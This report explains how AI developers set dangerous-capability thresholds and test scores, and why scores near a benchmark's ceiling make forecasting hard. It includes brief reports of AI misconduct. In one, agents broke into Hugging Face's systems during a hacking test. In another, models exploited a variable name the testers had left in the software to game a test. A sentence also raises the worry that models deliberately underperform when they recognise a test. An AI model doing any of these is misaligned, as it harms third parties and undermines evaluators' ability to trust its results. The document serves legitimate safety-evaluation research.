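# Capability thresholds near the top of a benchmark's range and the problem of forecasting when AI models cross them

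## Capability thresholds and the test scores that stand in for them

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer or a regulator requires stronger safeguards. Developers usually describe it in words, for instance as the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. Testing this directly would mean making the weapon, so developers give their models related but safer tasks and infer the ability from the scores. The score that prompts concern is often a human expert's, and it is often near the top of the test's range, where large differences in ability produce small differences in score. This makes it hard to forecast when a model will cross a threshold, and hard to tell how far beyond the threshold a model is once it has passed the test.

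### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Most of these tests are suites, also called benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with one overall score, usually the percentage of tasks the model solves.

In biology, the tasks are mostly questions. For example, a model might read a description of a failed laboratory procedure and have to explain what went wrong. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, divides making a biological weapon into five stages, from first idea to release. Domain experts write tests for each stage, including some on laboratory troubleshooting.

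In a hacking test, the model gets software with a known flaw and tries to write a working exploit, a program that uses the flaw to make the software do something its owner doesn't allow. A computer can check whether the exploit works, so scoring is quick and fairly objective.

Tests of automated AI research use tasks like those AI companies pay engineers to do, such as making a slow training program run faster. Testers often describe a task's difficulty by how long a person would need to do it. In a running history of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) mentions tasks that take an expert two to eight hours as an early yardstick for autonomous work.

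### What a safety framework promises

Developers set out their thresholds in safety frameworks, public documents that pair each level of dangerous ability with the safeguards it requires. Some safeguards protect against misuse: training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts for suspicious behaviour. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft.

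Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level and adequate safeguards were not ready. Other companies followed with their own frameworks, and GovAI traces rules in California, New York and the European Union back to these documents. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that eight companies' policies include conditions for halting development.

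OpenAI has two levels. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, while one at the "Critical" level needs them during development. In the 2025 text, OpenAI commits to halting further development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified those safeguards. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches a "critical capability level" needs a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before general release.

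These promises have become more conditional. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations alone. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. OpenAI allows itself to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but only if it says so publicly and stays more protective than that competitor. Google considers whether other publicly available models already have the same capability. Crossing a threshold therefore leads to analysis and protective work but does not always stop a release.

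### Harm, threshold and score

The harm that people fear, the capability threshold, and the score that stands in for that threshold are easily confused. The harm is an event, which OpenAI considers severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The capability threshold describes what a model can do, whether or not anyone ever uses it to cause harm. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology, for example, if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The threshold score is a number on a particular test suite that the developer treats as a sign that a model has reached, or may have reached, the capability threshold. OpenAI calls these scores "indicative thresholds" and sets them before it runs the tests.

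Not every company has set test scores to stand in for its capability thresholds. Anthropic's thresholds are detailed. A model reaches the one for automated AI research if it can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. But Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests it will use to decide whether a model has reached the threshold.

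Developers start with the harm and work down to the tests. Google, for example, identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and defines the critical level as the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to do so. A tester has to reason in the other direction, from a score back to the harm, and each step can go wrong.

In 2026, for example, OpenAI tested a model named Astra on ExploitBench, a suite of exploit-writing tasks. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a score of 100%. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them with no human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a stated goal.

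A model's ExploitBench score may overstate its skill, because the flaws in the benchmark were already known and the model may have seen the solutions in its training data. Because of this concern, OpenAI built a second suite from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra still wrote working exploits for these flaws far more often than the company's previous model, so memorization cannot fully explain its ExploitBench score.

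ExploitBench gives the model the flaw to exploit, but the capability threshold requires finding unreported flaws in many systems. A perfect score on the suite leaves that ability almost untested. OpenAI had experts set Astra to work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, where it found unknown flaws and combined them into complete attacks. This is much stronger evidence than the 100% score. However, the published examples cover only one browser and one operating system, so it takes judgement to decide whether Astra could do the same in "many" critical systems.

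The last step, from capability to harm, depends mostly on things outside the model. Either a malicious user has to get access to the model, get round its refusals, evade monitoring and find the targets unprepared, or the model itself has to act without authorisation. Safeguards work on this step and don't change the capability, which is how OpenAI could conclude that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold and was still fit for release.

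### Why low scores are better evidence than high ones

To rule out a capability is to show from evidence that a model lacks it. Low scores can do this. High scores mostly cannot do the opposite job of showing that the capability is there. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to explain how its practices fit Californian and European rules, the company writes that some tests can help rule a threshold out, but "passing them does not establish that the threshold has actually been reached". (To "pass" such a test is to score high on it, which from a safety point of view is the bad result.)

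Low scores on these tests are more conclusive than high ones because testers choose tasks that are necessary for the dangerous capability but not sufficient for it. Suppose every model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen would score at least 80% on a set of troubleshooting questions, and so would half of the models that can't. A model that scores 30% then lacks the capability, but one that scores 90% may or may not have it. If the tester gave even odds beforehand that the model had the capability, the high score should raise the estimate to two in three, which is some evidence but not enough to establish it.

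This need not be true of every test. If the task is the dangerous act itself, success shows that the model can do it. Hacking tests can come close to that, because a tester can let a model attack a real browser on an isolated machine. Biology tests cannot come nearly as close, because even laboratory studies have to use safe substitutes for the dangerous act. OpenAI lists laboratory studies among its "deep dives", the slower and costlier investigations it uses to check the results of automated tests.

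A low score is strong evidence that a model lacks a capability only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. A model that refuses to answer scores badly whatever it knows, so OpenAI tests versions that almost never refuse. It also gives them the best available scaffolds, the surrounding software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. These precautions are easy to neglect. Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy in 2024 and admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. A newer worry is that a model may recognise a test and do badly on purpose. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a separate section on this within its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear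 risks.

Better methods for eliciting a model's capabilities may also appear after the test is over, so OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people will get out of the model later. If that is right, a score just below the threshold score is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability, and only a much lower score is strong evidence.

OpenAI says that when it can no longer rule a capability out but has not shown that a model has it, it has treated the model as having crossed the threshold. This cautious rule splits "the date of crossing" into two dates: the day when the tests stop ruling the capability out, and the day when a model really has it. For Astra the two findings came less than four weeks apart, but the gap could as easily be a year, or the second finding might never follow. The first date depends heavily on how hard the tests are. If they are easy,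 it comes sooner, and the developer then has only slower and more subjective evidence. Anthropic described this difficulty in February 2026, when it wrote that confidently ruling out its threshold for AI research was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

### Who wants forecasts, and why

Safeguards take time to build, so a developer that waits for a finding before starting will be late. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra and was pausing internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. By August 18, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), much of that work was still on hold while engineers moved it to better-isolated systems.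 The company had also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was on hold. Astra was only part of the reason. A separate incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a hacking test, had prompted the first restrictions. The delay therefore doesn't isolate the effect of crossing a threshold, but it does give a sense of how much work is involved. A company could do much of that work earlier, and with less disruption, if it knew roughly when it would need the safeguards.

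The frameworks already rely on forecasts. OpenAI commits to begin work on safeguards once a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, before any formal finding. Google sets "alert thresholds", scores meant to show that a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. To set one, Google has to estimate how much capabilities will improve between assessments, and it says it may test more often or adjust the alert if progress speeds up. Anthropic's first policy attempted a more exact forecast, with a safety buffer wide enough to cover a sixfold scale-up of training. In its 2024 review, the company acknowledged that its techniques could not give confident predictions of that kind and that it had relied instead on observation and rough guesses. It saw little danger in this while capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become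 necessary later.

The EU's AI Act puts special duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which now requires a forecast. The European Commission describes the code's safety chapter as relevant to only a limited number of providers, and the experts who led the drafting had about 5 to 15 in mind. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, available in English from the Future of Life Institute, requires signatories to define capability thresholds, called "systemic risk tiers", for the main dangers. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above any level the model has reached.

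For each risk with such tiers, the company must estimate when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may draw on surveys or on forecasts made jointly with other companies. The company must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties. Signatories also promise their best efforts to collect information for these estimates after a model is on the market. The company must include the estimates in its framework, which it sends unredacted to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. METR (2025) published a template for such frameworks with a section called "Estimated timelines to higher tiers".

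The duty has some practical effect, because a signatory must act before proceeding if it can foresee that a model's risks will soon stop being acceptable. But the code doesn't specify a forecasting method. Signatories have to estimate when a model will reach a tier, which is defined by what a model can do. A company's most regular evidence of that is its record of test scores, so the obvious method is to extend the trend in scores until it reaches the threshold score. How reliable the resulting forecast is depends on where the threshold score lies on the test's scale.

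## Expert baselines and why they often fall near the top of a test

An expert baseline is the score that a defined group of human experts gets on a test under stated conditions. It helps readers interpret a model's score. For example, 48% on a set of laboratory questions means little without knowing that four in five biologists with PhDs get less than 37%. Many threshold scores are expert baselines, so they depend on how testers chose the experts and the conditions they set for them.

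### How testers make a baseline

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) describes an expert baseline for three biology tasks done on a computer: designing DNA fragments that a laboratory can join into a longer sequence, disguising fragments from the software that DNA suppliers use to spot dangerous orders, and programming a laboratory robot. The researchers recruited people with a PhD in molecular or computational biology, or equivalent industry experience, plus at least a year of laboratory work in molecular biology and two years of Python programming. Participants had up to five hours per task and earned $200 for each one they finished. The researchers forbade AI help and checked for it by taking screenshots and comparing participants' answers with AI-written ones. Each task had 9 to 13 participants, and the mean scores were 33%, 22% and 20%.

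Different choices in the study's design would have given different numbers. The participants spent a total of 175 hours, about five per attempt, so most of them seem to have used nearly all their allowed time and might have done better with more. A fee of $200 for up to five hours is modest for a specialist and may not have motivated everyone to do their best. The panels were small, and the researchers put a margin of 12 points either way on the 33%. They also corrected simple syntax errors in people's code before scoring it. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the suite, saw the same kind of error in scripts by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If nobody corrects the models' errors, the comparison slightly favours the humans.

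Readers can weigh such details only if developers publish them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, asks developers to report the number of human participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, the conditions they worked under, and any important difference between their test and the model's.

Who counts as an expert depends on the purpose of the comparison. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, which suits the question of whether AI has reached ordinary human ability. A biosecurity tester wants to know whether a model could stand in for the specialist that a malicious group lacks, and so needs a baseline from specialists. Even specialists rarely take the whole test, and SecureBio often gives each one only a subset of the questions. On its World-Class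 Biology test, which has 96 questions on very rare knowledge, GPT-5.5 outscored everyone except one person who had answered just two questions. The best human score is therefore a poor baseline, because one person can set it through luck or a good match with a couple of questions.

### Which expert score becomes the line

After experts take a test, the tester has to turn the experts' results into one baseline, and the choice of method can matter more than any earlier step. OpenAI has a set of 60 multiple-choice questions, written with Gryphon Scientific, on knowledge that people normally gain only through laboratory work. In August 2025, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gave two baselines for it. The expert at the 80th percentile, who did better than four in five of the others, scored 63%. The experts' consensus, which takes their most common answer to each question,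 scored 80%. Every model OpenAI tested beat the 80th-percentile expert but not the consensus.

An expert consensus usually scores higher than its individual members because they make different mistakes. If three experts each have a 70% chance of knowing an answer, independently of one another, at least two of them will get it right 78% of the time. The gain is larger with a bigger panel, unless the experts share the same misconceptions. A consensus baseline therefore measures a group's performance and is higher than nearly any individual's score.

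On ProtocolQA, a set of 108 questions about errors in published laboratory procedures, OpenAI tested 19 scientists with PhDs. The median was 42%, and the threshold score is 54%. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 41.4%, or 45.4% if refusals count as successes. It falls short of 54% either way, but whether it matches the median expert depends on how one treats a handful of refusals. (The 2025 card calls the 54% a consensus and the 2026 card calls it the 80th percentile. The second label is more plausible, since people writing free-form answers rarely produce a "most common" one.)

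Percentiles from small panels also depend heavily on who is on the panel. TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI's set of 156 questions about unpublished procedures, has a threshold of 36.4%, the 80th percentile of 12 experts. That is roughly the third-highest score, and a different 12 experts could easily have moved it by several percentage points.

None of these statistics is right for every purpose. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns meaningful help to novices, and a novice who can consult a median expert already has a good deal of help. A line at the 80th percentile therefore seems too high for that purpose, and a line at a committee's score even more so. The best argument for a high line is that these tests cover only some of the skills needed, so a model with a middling score probably lacks some of the untested ones. That may be true, but the baseline provides no evidence about untested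 skills.

### Why few tasks lie above expert level

Test writers need to know the right answer. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) points out that test writers therefore pick clearly answerable problems with checkable solutions, rather than sampling at random from all possible problems. Harder tasks need authors who work at the edge of human ability, where specialists may dispute what is true. Esposito and Zhang expect the cost of such tasks to rise faster and faster with difficulty. Their model assumes this, which is reasonable given how few people can write them.

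Review removes more of the hardest questions. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* describes a biology suite for which 173 scientists wrote the tasks and reviewers relied on either a verifiable answer or at least 90% agreement among experts. Agreeing with an answer is easier than producing it, so experts wouldn't necessarily score 90% on the test. But questions that divide the best people in a field are unlikely to pass this kind of review, and those are the questions on which a model could show that it knows more than they do.

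ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games meant to test general reasoning. People could solve every game in testing, while the leading models scored below 1% when it came out. R&D World reported that Astra has since scored 99.9% with software from OpenAI that preserves its reasoning between moves. Astra also needed about half as many moves per level as the median person, but a score that counted only solved games would not reflect that difference.

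A test can include tasks beyond expert level if the answers don't have to come from experts. A computer can check whether an exploit works even if no human would have found it. In biology, OpenAI now has models predict the results of unpublished experiments, such as how well a virus shell with an altered sequence will package its contents, and the laboratory's measurements supply the answers. But such tests have no natural human baseline to use as a threshold, and OpenAI set several of its thresholds from internal discussion and a survey of 14 experts.

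### The Virology Capabilities Test

Experts can score far below 100% even on tasks that experts wrote and checked. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions on practical laboratory problems, some with images. Each question describes a situation and lists four to ten statements, and SecureBio gives credit only for choosing every true statement and no false one. According to SecureBio's preprint, which OpenAI cites, 36 virologists averaged 22.1%, and the 78th percentile was 30.8%. OpenAI rounds the second figure up to 31% and uses it as its threshold score.

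Models have passed that line while still scoring well below the maximum. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in April 2026, higher than every expert who had taken the test, and Astra scored 55.8% in September. Models that anyone can download are not far behind, if at all. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 of them on the 107 text-only questions of a newer version of the test, where experts scored 21.1%. The best, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%, and the company's own model, Beam, scored 52%.

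The all-or-nothing rule accounts for much of the low human score. Suppose a question has six statements and an expert judges each one correctly 78% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of getting all six right is 0.78 to the sixth power, or about 22%. A model that judges each statement correctly 91% of the time gets about 57%. If SecureBio gave credit for each statement, the two would score 78% and 91%, and the human baseline would look rather high. The human score also depends on the choice of questions. On an earlier set of 350 SecureBio virology questions, which OpenAI was using in 2025, the human average was 40%.

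Scores above the expert baseline are also less superhuman than they look. Virologists wrote the questions and other virologists reviewed them, so somebody knew each answer, but hands-on knowledge is very scattered among specialists. On SecureBio's test on dangerous human pathogens, experts answered questions matched to their own fields, and the median expert still scored below 31%. A model that scored 100% on the virology test would match the right specialist on every question, which no single person can do, but it would not have shown that it knows anything virologists as a group don't.

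So expert committees tend to score near the top of a test, but individual experts often don't. The answer key, which defines 100%, is itself the best the field could agree on. A typical individual can score anywhere, and on most of the newer biology tests scores in the bottom half of the scale.

A test with a low expert baseline can also stop being useful. Experts averaged 33% on ABC-Bench's fragment-design task, but Reflection AI found that GLM-5.2 and two other downloadable models passed every attempt they completed. The task's ten DNA sequences all require much the same method, so a model that has mastered it can solve all ten. The virology questions vary far more, which is probably why models' scores on them rise more slowly.

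### Where a line lies between chance and the ceiling

The nominal ceiling of a test is the highest score its scale allows, usually 100%. The effective ceiling is the highest score a flawless test-taker could get, and it is lower than the nominal ceiling if some answer keys are wrong or some tasks are broken. If 6 of 60 questions have a wrong key, a flawless test-taker will score about 90%.

Faults of this kind turn up in tests for dangerous capabilities. The instructions in SecureBio's question sets showed an answer format containing a dollar sign. Some models copied the sign, and the scoring program treated their clear answers as missing until Reflection AI corrected for it. Faults can also push scores up. In a protein-binding test that OpenAI has since retired, some versions of a model worked out the number of correct options from a variable name the testers had left in the software.

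Models have solved all ten fragment-design tasks, so that suite's effective ceiling must be 100%. For the question sets, the best honest score so far gives only a lower limit on the ceiling. OpenAI thinks TroubleshootingBench "may be approaching saturation" although Astra scored only 48.4% on it, or 63.5% with refusals counted as successes. Either the company suspects that the effective ceiling is well below 100%, or successive models have stopped improving for some other reason.

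The bottom of the scale needs a correction too, because guessing earns points. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, notes that picking an answer from a list is different evidence from recalling it unaided. Subtracting the chance level removes the points that pure guessing would earn, though not those from half-remembering. The position of a threshold score is then

position = (threshold score − chance level) ÷ (effective ceiling − chance level).

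A position of 0% means the line is at the score expected from guessing, and 100% means only a flawless test-taker can reach it. The table gives the positions of three of OpenAI's lines, first with a perfect answer key and then with an effective ceiling of 90%, chosen only to show how much the ceiling matters. On the virology test, random guessing would succeed about 6% of the time on questions with four statements and 0.1% on those with ten, so the table uses a guessing rate of 2%.

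| Test | Line | Threshold score | Chance level | Position if ceiling is 100% | Position if ceiling is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge (60 questions) | Expert consensus | 80% | 25% | 73% | 85% |
| ProtocolQA, free-form answers | 80th percentile | 54% | about 0% | 54% | 60% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 80th percentile | 31% | about 2% | 30% | 33% |

Only the consensus line is near the top, and a few bad questions would move it more than the other lines. Astra scored 63.3% on that test, or 90% with refusals counted as successes. Out of 60 questions, it got 38 right, refused or only partly answered 16, and got 6 wrong. If it would have done as well on those 16 as on the rest, its true score is about 86%, which is above the consensus line. Astra would then be only a handful of questions short of a perfect score, and we can't know whether the errors are in its answers or in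 the answer keys without checking the keys.

### When the last few points matter most

A developer might still want a threshold near the top, because some harms require near-perfect reliability. Suppose a project has ten steps and a mistake in any of them ruins it. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time will complete the project about once in a thousand attempts. At 90% per step it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time, so most of the increase comes from the last nine points. On this view, a model that scores 80% on a test of the steps is still nearly harmless, and the threshold should be above 90%.

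The argument depends on each step getting only one attempt. Beam passed 82% of its attempts at fragment design, and within three attempts it solved all ten sequences at least once. At 82% per step, a ten-step project succeeds about 14% of the time with one try at each step, and about 94% of the time with three independent tries. Liu and colleagues saw something similar in a real laboratory, where an older OpenAI model wrote scripts for a robot that joined pieces of DNA. The first scripts often contained errors, but the model fixed them after seeing the error messages, and all three experiments worked. The model did better there than in the simulated test, apparently because it didn't always check its own work in simulation.

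Retrying works when a failure has few consequences and is easy to recognise. Much hacking meets both conditions, because attackers can test an exploit on a private copy of the software as often as they like. A model that writes a working exploit once in 20 tries has a 95% chance of at least one success in 60, so it would be useful to attackers long before it reached a threshold near the top of a hacking test. A high threshold is much easier to justify if a failed attempt alerts the defenders, uses up material that is hard to replace, or goes unnoticed until the end. A novice in a laboratory may well miss a mistake until the end, because they often lack the skill to see that a step has gone wrong.

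Even then, a high score on a question test is weak evidence of reliability. A score of 95% doesn't show whether a model fails at random on one question in 20, where a second try usually helps, or always fails on the same 5% of topics, where it doesn't. The whole argument also depends on the difference between 95% and 99%, which is only two or three questions in a set of 60. A modest number of faulty answer keys could account for a bigger difference than that.

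## How much a score reveals at different points on a test's scale

A gain of three percentage points can be a small improvement or a large one, depending on the starting score. A model that goes from 50% to 53% on a test has eliminated 6% of its failures, while one that goes from 95% to 98% has eliminated 60%. Researchers can use item response theory to calculate how much a score reveals about ability at each point on a test's scale. Psychometricians developed the theory for human exams from the 1950s onwards, and AI researchers have recently begun applying it to language models.

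### The chance of solving a task

The theory gives each test-taker an ability and each task a difficulty, and measures both on the same scale. A task's difficulty is the ability at which a test-taker has an even chance of solving it. The usual version also gives each task a slope, which sets how quickly the chance of success rises as ability passes the difficulty. The chance of success, p, is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty))).

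This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and flattens at both ends. The same formula rearranged is

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = slope × (ability − difficulty).

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, known as the logit, which is also the unit of ability. If the slope is 1, each extra logit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.7. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds 50% of the time. With one more logit of ability it succeeds 73% of the time, and with two, three, four and five more it succeeds 88%, 95%, 98.2% and 99.3% of the time. The first extra logit therefore adds 23 percentage points, while the fifth adds about one.

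Researchers infer abilities, difficulties and slopes from a table of which models solved which tasks, using a computer to find the values that best fit the results. The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability and that, among models of equal ability, success on one task doesn't help predict success on another.

### How much one task reveals

Suppose a tester has to estimate a model's ability from a single task. The result is useful if the chance of success changes a lot with ability, and less useful if luck plays a large part in it. For the logistic curve, the chance of success rises at a rate of slope × p(1 − p) per logit. The variance of a pass-or-fail result, which measures the luck, is p(1 − p). Statisticians define the information in the result as the square of the first quantity divided by the second:

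information = [slope × p(1 − p)]² ÷ [p(1 − p)] = slope² × p(1 − p).

With a slope of 1, the information a task gives about a model's ability is 0.25 when the model has an even chance of solving it, 0.09 when the chance is 90%, and 0.0099 when the chance is 99%. The last figure is about 25 times smaller than the first. When a model is nearly certain to solve a task, a better model is too, so a pass does little to separate them. A failure would tell us more about the model's ability, but failures are rare.

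A steep slope helps only near the task's difficulty. A task with a slope of 2 gives four times as much information as one with a slope of 1 about a model that has an even chance on both. For a model three logits above their shared difficulty, the steep task gives only about a fifth as much as the shallow one, because success on it is almost guaranteed. It therefore makes little sense to call a task or a benchmark informative without giving an ability level. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) similarly describes the information in a set of tasks as local.

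If the results are independent, the information from different tasks adds up. The standard error of ability, which is the typical size of the error in the estimate, is then

standard error = 1 ÷ √(total information).

Using four times as many equally useful tasks halves the error. The error falls by less if the tasks are near-copies of one another, like the ten DNA sequences in ABC-Bench.

### A hundred equally hard tasks

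For a suite of 100 tasks with the same difficulty and a slope of 1, the expected score is p and the total information is 100 × p(1 − p). The table also shows how many percentage points an extra logit of ability adds at each score.

| Score | Ability above the tasks' difficulty | Points per logit | Standard error of the score | Standard error of ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 logits | 25 | 5.0 points | 0.20 logits |
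| 90% | 2.2 logits | 9 | 3.0 points | 0.33 logits |
| 95% | 2.9 logits | 4.75 | 2.2 points | 0.46 logits |
| 99% | 4.6 logits | 1 | 1.0 point | 1.0 logits |

The two kinds of standard error move in opposite directions. If a tester wrote 100 new tasks of the same kind and ran the test again, a score of 50% would typically shift by about 5 points and a score of 99% by only one. The 99% is more stable only because it has so little room to move, so error bars on a chart of scores would misleadingly make it look like the best measurement. Similarly, a kitchen scale that stops at 5 kilograms gives very repeatable readings for anything heavier, but those readings don't show how much the item weighs.

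The error in ability equals the error in the score divided by the points per logit. At a score of 50%, that is 5 ÷ 25, or 0.20 logits, and at 99% it is 1 ÷ 1, or 1.0 logits. The error in ability is larger at 99% because the score's sensitivity to ability falls by a factor of 25, while its random error falls only by a factor of 5.

More tasks of the same difficulty can make up for this. A tester would need about 530 tasks to measure a model that scores 95% as precisely as 100 tasks measure one that scores 50%, and about 2,500 for a model that scores 99%.

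The figure of 1.0 logits at 99% is too kind as well, because it implies equal uncertainty in both directions. One failure in 100 is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.4%, using a standard 95% confidence interval. In logits, the model's ability could be 1.7 below the estimate or 3.7 above it. The uncertainty is therefore greater on the side that matters more for safety. (All this assumes that every task is sound. If some are broken, scores flatten out at the effective ceiling, and the information runs out there.)

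### Spreading the difficulties

The obvious alternative is to mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose the suite still has 100 tasks with a slope of 1, but their difficulties run evenly from −3 to +3 logits. For a model with an ability of 0, the tasks in the middle each give the full 0.25 units of information and those at the ends give only 0.045. Adding them all up comes to

total information = (100 ÷ 6) × [L(ability + 3) − L(ability − 3)],

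where L is the logistic function. At an ability of 0 the total is 15.1, against 25 for the equal-difficulty suite, so the standard error is 0.26 logits instead of 0.20. For a model at the centre, the mixed suite is only as good as 60 tasks of exactly the right difficulty. In return, it keeps working for stronger models.

| Ability | Score, equal difficulty | Standard error | Score, mixed difficulty | Standard error |
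|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.20 | 50% | 0.26 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.23 | 65% | 0.26 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.31 | 78% | 0.29 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.47 | 88% | 0.35 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.75 | 95% | 0.47 |
| 5 | 99% | 1.23 | 98% | 0.71 |

The mixed suite becomes more precise than the equal-difficulty suite at an ability of about 1.7, where a model scores 85% on the equal-difficulty suite. A model reaches 95% at an ability of 2.9 on the equal-difficulty suite and about 4.0 on the mixed suite, so the mixed suite stays useful for about one more logit of ability.

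The dynamic range of a suite is the span of ability over which it can tell test-takers apart. The span depends on how much error the tester will tolerate. With a maximum standard error of 0.5 logits, the equal-difficulty suite has a dynamic range of 6.3 logits and the mixed suite 8.3. That is a modest gain for losing 40 tasks' worth of precision at the centre. Spreading the tasks' difficulty is most worthwhile when the tester doesn't know in advance how able the models will be.

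Spreading out the tasks' difficulties also doesn't make a score of 95% more informative. The standard error of ability at that score is 0.46 logits on the equal-difficulty suite and 0.48 on the mixed one. When a model scores 95% on the mixed suite, most of the tasks are far too easy for it, and the hardest quarter supplies over 70% of the information. The mixed suite loses precision at a higher ability than the equal-difficulty suite does, but at about the same score.

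### Information in real suites

Real suites are much less tidy than these. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted the model to results from 192 language models on eight benchmarks. The benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests and answer truthfully, not whether they have dangerous skills, but the statistics work the same way. The researchers removed tasks on which every model had the same result, since these couldn't distinguish between models. Among the remaining tasks, slopes varied about tenfold within every benchmark. Because information depends on the square of the slope, the steepest task in a suite can provide as much information as a hundred of the shallowest, provided each has a difficulty close to the model's ability.

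A few well-chosen tasks can therefore provide most of the information about a model's ability. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose each new task to suit the current estimate of a model's ability, about ten tasks were enough to recover its score on several of the benchmarks, which contain hundreds of tasks each.

WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that researchers use as a proxy for hazardous biology knowledge, is just as uneven. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that the great majority of its questions give little information about a model of middling ability, and a few steep questions dominate the total. The number of questions in a suite is therefore a poor guide to its precision, and testers have to look at the individual tasks to know whether the suite can measure a particular model.

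The strongest and weakest models are the hardest to measure. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) compares five ability levels, from the weakest model to the strongest. A large share of the tasks gave almost no information, less than 0.0001 units each, and this share was largest at the two extremes. This loss of information comes partly from treating the estimated task difficulties as exact. The loss largely disappeared when the calculation allowed for errors in those estimates, so some tasks that appear uninformative may still separate the best models.

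### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known use of this kind of model in AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks into one scale of general capability, so that people can compare models over periods longer than any single benchmark lasts. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Results on individual questions are often unavailable, so they treat a whole benchmark as if it were one task:

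expected score = L(slope × (capability − difficulty)).

A benchmark's difficulty is the capability at which a model should score 50%. Its slope mostly reflects how varied its tasks are. If they range from very easy to very hard, the overall score rises slowly with capability, as in the mixed suite above.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, about 145 points on the index. A model needs about 35 extra index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, which consists of unusual machine-learning problems, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Between 140 and 150 points, the expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI and from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore much better at separating models in that range, but its scores approach the maximum at a lower index level. By Epoch AI's formula, a model should reach 95% on ARC-AGI at about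 159 points and on WeirdML at about 182. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 162 on the index.

The flattening is visible in the raw data too. Epoch AI has published scores on a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, alongside the models' index values at the time. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 were about 5 index points apart and scored 45% and 73%. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 were about 6 points apart, and both scored 87%. On FrontierMath, which is much harder, GPT-5 scored 25% and GPT-5 mini scored 20%. The exact tie on the mock AIME was partly luck, since GPT-5 scored 91% when set to reason for longer. The index also isn't an independent check, because it is calculated partly from these same scores.

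Scores near the bottom of the mock AIME are no more informative. GPT-4 scored 1% and the small model Llama 3.1-8B scored 3%, although GPT-4 was 10 points ahead on the index, so scores that low can't even rank the models correctly.

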